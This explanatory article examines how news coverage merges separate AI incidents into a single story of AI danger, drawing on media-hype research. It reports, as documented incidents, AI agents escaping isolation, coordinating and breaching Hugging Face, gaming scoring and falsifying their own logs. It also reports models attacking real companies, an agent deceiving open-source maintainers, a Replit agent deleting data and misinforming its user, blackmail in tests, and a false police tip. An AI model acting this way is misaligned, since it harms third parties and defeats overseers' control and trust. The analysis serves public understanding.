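# How vivid incidents combine into public narratives about AI danger

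## What is an AI incident, and when have several become one story?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused, or nearly caused, harm outside a purely experimental setting. News organisations report such events individually, but also as episodes in a single story about AI getting out of hand, which was especially prominent in the summer and autumn of 2026. That September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly. The PBS website ran the Associated Press account, Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), with a link near the top to a story about AI agents hacking computer systems. A reader could easily read the two as one piece of news. Judging whether that would be a mistake requires defining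 some terms first.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It uses the term for events that harmed someone or could have done so. Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that caused actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses separately, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive, includes both harms and near harms. The broader definition is better suited to a study of public alarm, because a near miss can frighten people as much as an injury does.

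### Five kinds of event

Headlines about dangerous AI draw on at least five kinds of event, and only some of them are incidents.

A test finding is worrying behaviour that researchers have seen only in a constructed experiment, with no outside party affected. The best-known example dates from 2025, when Anthropic gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company. From the messages, a model could discover that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers also gave the model a goal that clashed with the company's plans. They tested 16 models from several developers, and most attempted blackmail at least sometimes, at rates ranging from about zero to 96% of runs. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96%. The researchers saw no such behaviour when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. They had also deliberately closed off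 gentler options, and Fortune (2025) quoted their statement that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The 96% figure applies to this one scenario and does not estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary office work.

Developers often run a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching the wider world. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from one. Researchers had instructed it to escape and to contact one of them. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which it had not been asked to do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the posting and explicitly excludes the escape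 and the email, since the model had been told to do both. That distinction is sound, because loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they did not authorise, and only the posting fits that description.

One kind of AI incident is a fault in a deployed product that reaches customers. Replit, a software company, sells an AI agent that writes code. An AI agent is a system that can use software tools to take actions over many steps, as well as answer questions. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, it deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when it was under instructions to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief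 executive then announced ordinary software engineering fixes: automatic separation between test and live databases, a better recovery system, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Deliberate misuse doesn't require a fault in that sense, because the user intends the harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state tricked its coding tool into attempting break-ins at about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 reported incidents and linked most of them to failures in how people used a system, with the harm mostly falling on someone other than the user.

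The last kind is a warning by an insider. No AI system has done anything, so the warning is testimony, and its value depends on what the person knew and was willing to disclose. CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma left his post as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026 with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril". He did not explain why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the same week, was much more specific. She objected to advertising in a chatbot to which people had confided their medical fears and relationship problems.

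Of these examples, the Replit deletion and the espionage campaign are clearly AI incidents, while the blackmail experiment and the resignations are not. The Mythos escape is borderline. If it became an incident, it did so when the model posted to public websites.

### Merging

Merging means presenting events with different causes, victims and remedies as instances of one danger. The presentation may or may not be accurate, since such events can still have something important in common.

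Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a short news item from March, combines several cases into one story. Its main subject was ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was developing. During training, and without instruction, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The item also mentioned a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot had drawn a Florida man into delusions that ended in his suicide, an engineer's agent that went looking for a job unprompted, and a 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4 could conceal its intentions and act to keep itself running. It concluded that "AI agents going beyond their prompts are no longer rare."

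That sentence fits ROME and the job-hunting agent well enough, but it fits the lawsuit badly. The complaint, as Axios described it, concerns what a chatbot told a vulnerable man, and no agent exceeded its instructions. The remedies also differ. ROME's developers tightened its restrictions and changed its training, which would not help a person in a delusional state who is talking to a different company's chatbot. The Claude finding came from Anthropic's own researchers and had no victim.

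Software can merge events too. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents, and some of its text is machine-written and does not represent the organisation's views. In the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), the generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident lists a wrongful-death suit, deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud service and AI toys that shared explicit material with children, but does not mention ROME.

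Events of the same kind can also merge. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI left the same week as Sharma and Hitzig, and CNN described a "wave" of departures by people raising the alarm. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) went further in its headline, attaching Sharma's phrase about a world in peril to researchers at both companies. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, looked at the reasons one by one and concluded that the departures had little in common. Sharma was leaving to write poetry, and his letter attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one. The xAI staff gave little explanation. CNN's report did set out each person's stated reasons, so an attentive reader could have seen that they differed.

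Heavy coverage means many reports of one event, whereas a merged story combines several events, sometimes in a single report. The AI Incident Database is designed to keep the two separate by giving each event or traceable episode one entry, which can hold any number of news reports. However, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that some entries contain media accounts that had already combined related incidents into a single narrative.

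Heavy coverage can also mislead. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) omits the researchers' instruction to do so. A fuller account of the event would correct this omission, but checking whether several events belong in one story requires comparing them with one another.

### Why some events come to mind more easily

A merged story supplies examples, and people tend to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic and tested it in a series of experiments.

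In one experiment from *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played recorded lists of 39 names to people recruited at Stanford University. Two lists contained 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor counted as very famous, William Fulbright and Lana Turner as less so. Some listeners wrote down every name they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names (65%) and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones (42%). Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

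The result is strong evidence of the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size. Because the groups had 19 and 20 names, a listener could choose the wrong one as larger and be off by very little. Tversky and Kahneman thought availability was generally a sound guide to frequency, because frequent things are usually easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example memorable.

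Another of their experiments is more relevant to how incidents merge. They read out pairs of personality traits and later asked how often each pair had occurred. Listeners were mostly accurate, but they gave higher counts to pairs that seem to belong together, such as "selfish" and "greedy", than to unrelated pairs they had heard equally often. If news works the same way, people may overestimate how often a runaway agent and a chatbot death turn up together, because both already belong under "dangerous AI". This extrapolates from word lists to news, which the experiment did not test.

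A vivid event is one that is easy to picture and hard to forget. Tversky and Kahneman gave examples, but no experimental evidence for them. A doctor remembers the patients who attempted suicide better than the depressed patients who did not. A driver who passes an overturned car thinks for a while that an accident is more likely, and a film about an accidental nuclear war can make nuclear war seem more likely. In each example, a concrete scene or story leads up to a dramatic outcome that people dread.

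AI events vary in how much of this they offer. The blackmail experiment had an adulterous executive and a deadline. Replit's agent produced a confession, "I destroyed months of work in seconds", which is memorable whether or not anything like remorse lay behind it. The researcher who received the email from Claude Mythos Preview was eating a sandwich in a park. Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* put that detail directly under the headline. People will remember the sandwich, though it has no bearing on what the model could do. Other harms have no scene at all. Hoffmann mentions the damage that overreliance on AI may do to education, which rarely takes the form of a single event.

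The heuristic can therefore make people underrate a danger as well as overrate it. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Someone who judges AI by remembered incidents could similarly underrate a disaster that has no precedent.

### Attention, belief and policy

A vivid story may change how much people hear about a danger, what they think of it, or what governments do about it. Researchers need different evidence for each of these outcomes. Attention is the amount of coverage, searching and conversation about a subject, which researchers can count. Belief is what people think is true or likely, and to measure it researchers need surveys, preferably with the same question before and after the event. Policy consists of laws, rules, investigations and budgets.

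Any of them can change while the others don't. A person may read every report of the Mythos escape and remain unconvinced; Landymore himself allowed that the announcement might be "an expertly-executed hype maneuver". A much-discussed experiment doesn't automatically count in law, either. California's statute on the most capable AI models, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes in its definition of a "critical safety incident" a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That clause applies only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A test finding like the one that made Claude Opus 4 notorious falls outside it, however many people read about it. A count of articles about rogue AI is therefore poor evidence that the public has become more afraid, and a new law is poor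 evidence that the public asked for one.

### Two readings of the joined story

On one reading, combining incidents into a single story misleads the public. Hoffmann analyzed more than 200 cases, identified six mechanisms of harm, including misuse, malfunction and failures of human oversight, and found that they call for different remedies. Security measures against attackers, for example, do nothing about a system that works as intended but causes harm where it is deployed. People who see a single threat will look for a single remedy, probably the one suggested by the most dramatic incident. They may also mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in danger.

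The rival reading is that the story describes a real pattern. The events differ on the surface, but the systems behind them have much in common, including similar training methods and a growing freedom to act. Anthropic made a similar argument about its blackmail experiment, saying that the behaviour might be an aberration in one model, but that its appearance in models from several developers suggested something more systematic. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected ROME to an old warning from safety researchers about "convergent instrumental goals", which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final purpose. An agent that takes computing power without permission looks much like what they predicted. But ROME was a single agent in training, and the blackmail occurred in artificial scenarios. Anthropic wrote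 in a later post that what simulated tests show about real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

Both readings can be partly right about the same events. Henry Shevlin, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, told Manthorpe that the February wave was partly illusory because walkouts from AI companies had become more newsworthy, so observers noticed more clusters of them. He added that disputes over increasingly powerful systems might also be driving more people to leave. Neither his remarks nor CNN's report included a count of departures in earlier years, so we can't tell how much of the wave was new.

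## What happened in the AI incidents of 2026?

Most of the incidents behind the "rogue AI" coverage happened during tests of how well a model could hack. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers describe a fictional target, hide a piece of secret data on it (the flag), and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. They normally switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for real attacks, to measure the most it can do. In most such tests, the model is supposed to have no internet connection. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests.

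The public learned of these events out of order. The earliest known break-in took place in January, but Anthropic disclosed it only in September, after several later ones had become public. The incidents seemed to arrive in a rush partly because one company's announcement led others to review their old records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of the infrastructure behind its live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model was driving the agents or who was responsible. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. Staff found no tampering with the models and datasets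 that the public downloads. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had been running both on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

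The trouble had started two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that existed only to let them install software. OpenAI had meant the agents in that run to work in isolation. By 26 May an agent had also used the service to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May. When heavy use by agents knocked the service out on 4 July, the people who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI resumed testing after its security team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages.

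By 8 July the agents had found new ways to leave messages and get online. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the others. Over the next two days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test material into a public dataset. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full administrator control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the activity, and a day later they connected it to Hugging Face, which had already published its notice.

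Hugging Face was the main victim, but there were others. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two accounts they only read data, and they used the other two to relay traffic or store files. An early step in the attack also involved an application hosted on Modal, a cloud computing company. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Modal, a customer had left the application unsecured and Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

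Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

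OpenAI first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, but METR found that they were mainly looking for clues to how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags anyway. But they inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag and would disqualify them for cheating. The attack did nothing for their scores, because OpenAI's version of the software made no such check and the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening.

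OpenAI's figures support the claim about impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. However, the agents did not focus only on their scores. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective" in their messages.

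Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning, and left. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had asked it to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

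METR described the limits of its investigation in detail. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of events in May and June, and of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, comes only from OpenAI. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read much of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR said no unacknowledged removal was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

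OpenAI blamed both the models and its own precautions. In training, the research model had increasingly cheated in complicated ways, and some of that cheating had been rewarded. It also kept going on tasks that seemed hopeless. OpenAI had not applied the protections used in its public products. In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the standard ChatGPT set-up. The company also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the running text in which it reasons, but had not used it on the original tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it had in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face, but by then the company had spent weeks studying the attack.

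The attack is the clearest case of loss of control among the year's incidents. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, and they got around both restrictions.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic began checking its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, one of them in four runs.

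In each incident, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the tests, and neither company had noticed.

In the first case, the contractor had given a fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

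In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account there. At first it thought it needed a phone number to get one, and it tried to find money to buy the number. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malicious code. The model took credentials from that system and used them to enter the company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet it could see was staged, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026.

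An unnamed research model was responsible for the third. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

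The fourth break-in to be discovered was the earliest. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic's staff found a set of tests that their first search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. Anthropic found no other case as severe. It has studied the January case less closely than the others.

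The September account also changed the stated cause. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. It said the models had arguably been reasonable to think they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now described two faults in the models themselves: "biased reasoning", which means reading the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and "recklessness".

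The best evidence for the change comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Researchers edited what the model could see and restarted it from various points in the original run. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it went on attacking about as readily. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual outputs from the run on their own, were also much more likely to recognise a real system. The results for the other two models were mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model's decision to stop had been the most reassuring fact in the July account, but the model kept attacking in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

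The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the contractor's machines had been offline as intended. The connection made harm possible, and the models' reasoning determined how far it went. Because the prompts never specified which systems were off limits, these cases are less clear examples of loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face, although no one had authorised Opus 4.7 to attack a company it recognised as real.

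Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. The original model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic was cautious about these results because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

### Meta and Google

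Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark had exploited a security weakness at another company during a test. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quoted a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor in Anthropic's cases, for letting the model onto the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported the same day that configuration errors had put Meta's and Anthropic's models online, whereas OpenAI's had found their own way onto the internet.

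Google's case happened in May, but the company confirmed it only on 18 September, in response to reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Irregular had been running this test as well. Google's vice-president of security engineering said that the Gemini model had found public information online and guessed the login details for three companies' websites, which it took to be part of the exercise (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Although the access was unauthorised, the model reportedly retrieved no information from the sites (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

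### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its security exercises took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's staff noticed on 28 July, when monitoring software detected data leaving a test machine through a network used to hide the source of traffic. They shut the exercise down within about an hour. AISI made the incident public on 4 August (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

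AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would resemble what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The episode was less scattered than the count suggests, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

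That agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files that it intended them, or their AI tools, to run. In another part of the exercise, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

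AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. It explained the agents' actions as attempts to solve the challenge they had been set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI did not think the mistake explained everything, since some agents acted the same way when they had all they needed for a legitimate solution. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that a model's alignment training made this instruction unnecessary.

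The deception distinguishes this case from the other incidents involving Claude. In September, Anthropic wrote that in the four break-ins it examined, its models had never coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence. It excluded AISI's incident from that assessment and said it would examine that incident separately. AISI could not say when the agent understood that the people it was writing to were real.

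### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour during tests and in the company's own use of Claude. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

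A false tip sent through a police form got the attention. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out, which had nothing to do with hacking. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

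An AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide case to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in anywhere, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. According to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it, and it did no known damage to the case. The police department was still angry, and called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

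### Warnings in September

The insider warnings came in the middle of these disclosures. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) that he had warned that AI could cause human extinction, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The same issue reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, put the risk of extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade. He described this as his personal view, and also considered current models low-risk.

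Hubinger's two judgements are about different systems. He was talking about existing systems, including the models in the break-ins, and about systems that companies may build over the next ten years. The judgements can sound contradictory when a headline includes only the first. Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is about how companies behave, which readers can compare with the incident reports.

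The companies' own language had also become more urgent. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and postponed its largest planned training run. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that alignment and security had to mature faster than the models' abilities, and supported a coordinated and verifiable way to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

### The events by kind

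| Kind | Event | When it happened | Disclosure | Known effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped isolation during a security test | OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July, with precursors from May | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Private data and credentials taken; a few accounts elsewhere entered | Cheating and persistence by the models; missing safeguards |
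| Security test online by mistake | Four break-ins by Claude models | January to July | Anthropic, 30 July; Anthropic, 9 September | Data and credentials taken; some records deleted | Misconfiguration; later also biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Security test online by mistake | Muse Spark breaks into one company | By early August | Meta, 5 August | Unauthorised access | Misconfiguration |
| Security test online by mistake | Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Google, 18 September | Unauthorised access; reportedly no data taken | Misconfiguration |
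| Security test online on purpose | Agents target real people and an open-source project | 25–28 July | AISI, 4 August | No resulting harm found | Persistence; faulty instructions in some runs; weak monitoring |
| Ordinary web task | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 9 October | Tip filtered as spam | Instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
| Insider warning | Coxon's resignation; Hubinger's estimate | September | Their own statements | None; these are testimony | Does not apply |

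## How do journalists and advocates join separate events into one theme?

By October 2026, a newspaper reader could find the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Claude and Gemini models and the false tip to the Philadelphia police in a single article. Media researchers have studied for decades how articles come to group separate events like this, mostly in coverage of crime, accidents and child protection. They have described the steps in some detail, and the AI coverage of 2026 followed most of them.

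### Crime waves made of news

In "Crime Waves as Ideology" (1978), the sociologist Mark Fishman described a wave of crime reports that arose without a matching rise in crime. As Vasterman (2018) retells it in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, a television reporter took three small stories and presented them together as a rise in crimes against elderly people by offenders from ethnic minorities. This was a news theme, a general heading under which journalists present separate events as instances of one thing. Other newsrooms soon found cases that fitted the theme. Each case they ran made the next seem more newsworthy, and the outcry from politicians and unions gave them more to report. In waves like this, actual crime can stay the same or even fall.

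Every one of the stories could have been true. The misleading part was the trend, which no single story had to establish.

The American journalist Lincoln Steffens had confessed to something similar fifty years earlier. He and a rival, Jacob Riis, competed to report robberies until other papers joined in and the city seemed to be having a crime wave. Theodore Roosevelt, who then headed the police board, put a stop to it. Fishman also noticed that the authorities can help to end a wave as well as feed one, because journalists depend on them for information about crime.

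Dennis Loo's *Creating a Crime Wave* examines a larger example, from the United States in the 1990s, by comparing opinion polls, news coverage and crime statistics. In 1994, after an unprecedented wave of coverage, crime topped the polls as the nation's most important problem for the first time, even though crime was falling. The order of events suggests that the coverage changed public opinion, but a comparison of three trends can't rule out other influences.

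All such studies need a reliable count of crimes to compare with the count of stories. *The impact of a crime wave*, in the *Law & Society Review*, warns that police find it very hard to suppress crime but fairly easy to suppress reported crime. Steady police figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that crime itself held steady.

### What changes after a key event

Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995) avoided much of this problem in *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality* by studying what they called "genuine events", such as earthquakes, which news coverage by definition cannot influence. If reports of earthquakes multiply after a big one but earthquakes do not, the change must have come from the newsrooms.

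Kepplinger and Habermeier analysed coverage of AIDS, earthquakes and truck accidents before and after three key events. A key event is a striking event after which journalists report more events that resemble it. According to Vasterman, the study showed that journalists reported similar events much more often after the key event, and also ran much more related material, such as debates and statements from interest groups. Kepplinger and Habermeier described three ways in which such coverage can suggest an increase that has not happened. Journalists return more often to past events, give new ones more space, and make both look very much like the key event. The study examined coverage and not its audience, so it is a reasonable inference, but not a finding, that readers got a false impression.

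The political scientist Anne Hardy interviewed reporters just after the terrorist attacks in Brussels in March 2016. According to Vasterman's summary of her findings, related stories get into the news more easily during a wave of coverage, and newsrooms copy one another's choices. They copied most when they were unsure what to do, so general reporters would probably copy one another a good deal when covering a technical and unfamiliar subject like AI, though Hardy's reporters were covering terrorism.

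Journalists copying one another may be enough to produce a news wave. Annie Waldherr built a computer simulation of journalists who adjust to one another's reporting, and news waves appeared even without outside groups promoting the issue. When she added such groups, the waves became longer, more frequent and more volatile. A simulation can only show what might be sufficient, but this one suggests that advocates strengthen waves that could have started without them.

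Vasterman (1995) wrote that a sudden increase in news about a social problem might mean the problem is getting worse, but that it often has another explanation. In work published in 2004 and 2005, he defined "media hype" as a news wave that one event triggers and that processes within news production then enlarge. He later became dissatisfied with the term, since "hype" implies exaggeration, which researchers often cannot demonstrate because they have no independent count of the problem. The definition also assumed that one can separate events journalists report from events they help to cause. That works for car accidents but not for suicides, some of which may follow from reports of earlier ones. He now thinks of media hype as a way of working that newsrooms switch to in certain circumstances, which leaves open whether the danger is real.

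AI break-ins resemble the social problems that troubled Vasterman more than they resemble earthquakes. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its old tests, so news of one case increased the number of known cases. Kepplinger and Habermeier's method requires comparing news reports with an independent count of events, which isn't available for a wave of AI reports after July 2026.

### Past cases as templates

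An old story can also shape how journalists and audiences understand a new one. For *Media templates*, Kitzinger (2000) analysed news reports, interviewed journalists and held discussions with 49 groups (270 people) about child sexual abuse. A 1987 case from the English county of Cleveland came up repeatedly. The authorities there took 121 children into care after two paediatricians diagnosed signs of abuse. Parents disputed the diagnoses, most of the children eventually went home, and the press broadly presented the affair as an attack on innocent families by incompetent professionals.

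In 1991, four years after the Cleveland case, social workers in Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, removed nine children from five families. The children later returned home and nobody faced charges. British national newspapers and television news mentioned Cleveland more than 200 times that year, but only a handful of those reports contained anything new about it. Most used it to explain other cases. One journalist told Kitzinger that failing to link Orkney with Cleveland would have been a dereliction of duty. Orkney's social services department insisted that the cases were different, with little success.

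Kitzinger called Cleveland a media template, a past event that journalists use to explain later ones, often as proof of a continuing problem. A template has one main meaning, which people rarely question. More than half of her groups brought up Cleveland without prompting, and some people reconstructed the events in Orkney from their memories of Cleveland.

Their memories were incomplete. A 1997 television documentary reported that an independent panel had confirmed most of the diagnoses, and that the disputed medical test was rarely the only evidence. Kitzinger notes that this undermined the simple version of the story, though it did not prove the accusations. Not everyone in her groups accepted the template. Some recalled other cases, in which social workers had failed to act and children had died at home. Others reasoned that after Cleveland no social worker would risk a career without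 good grounds.

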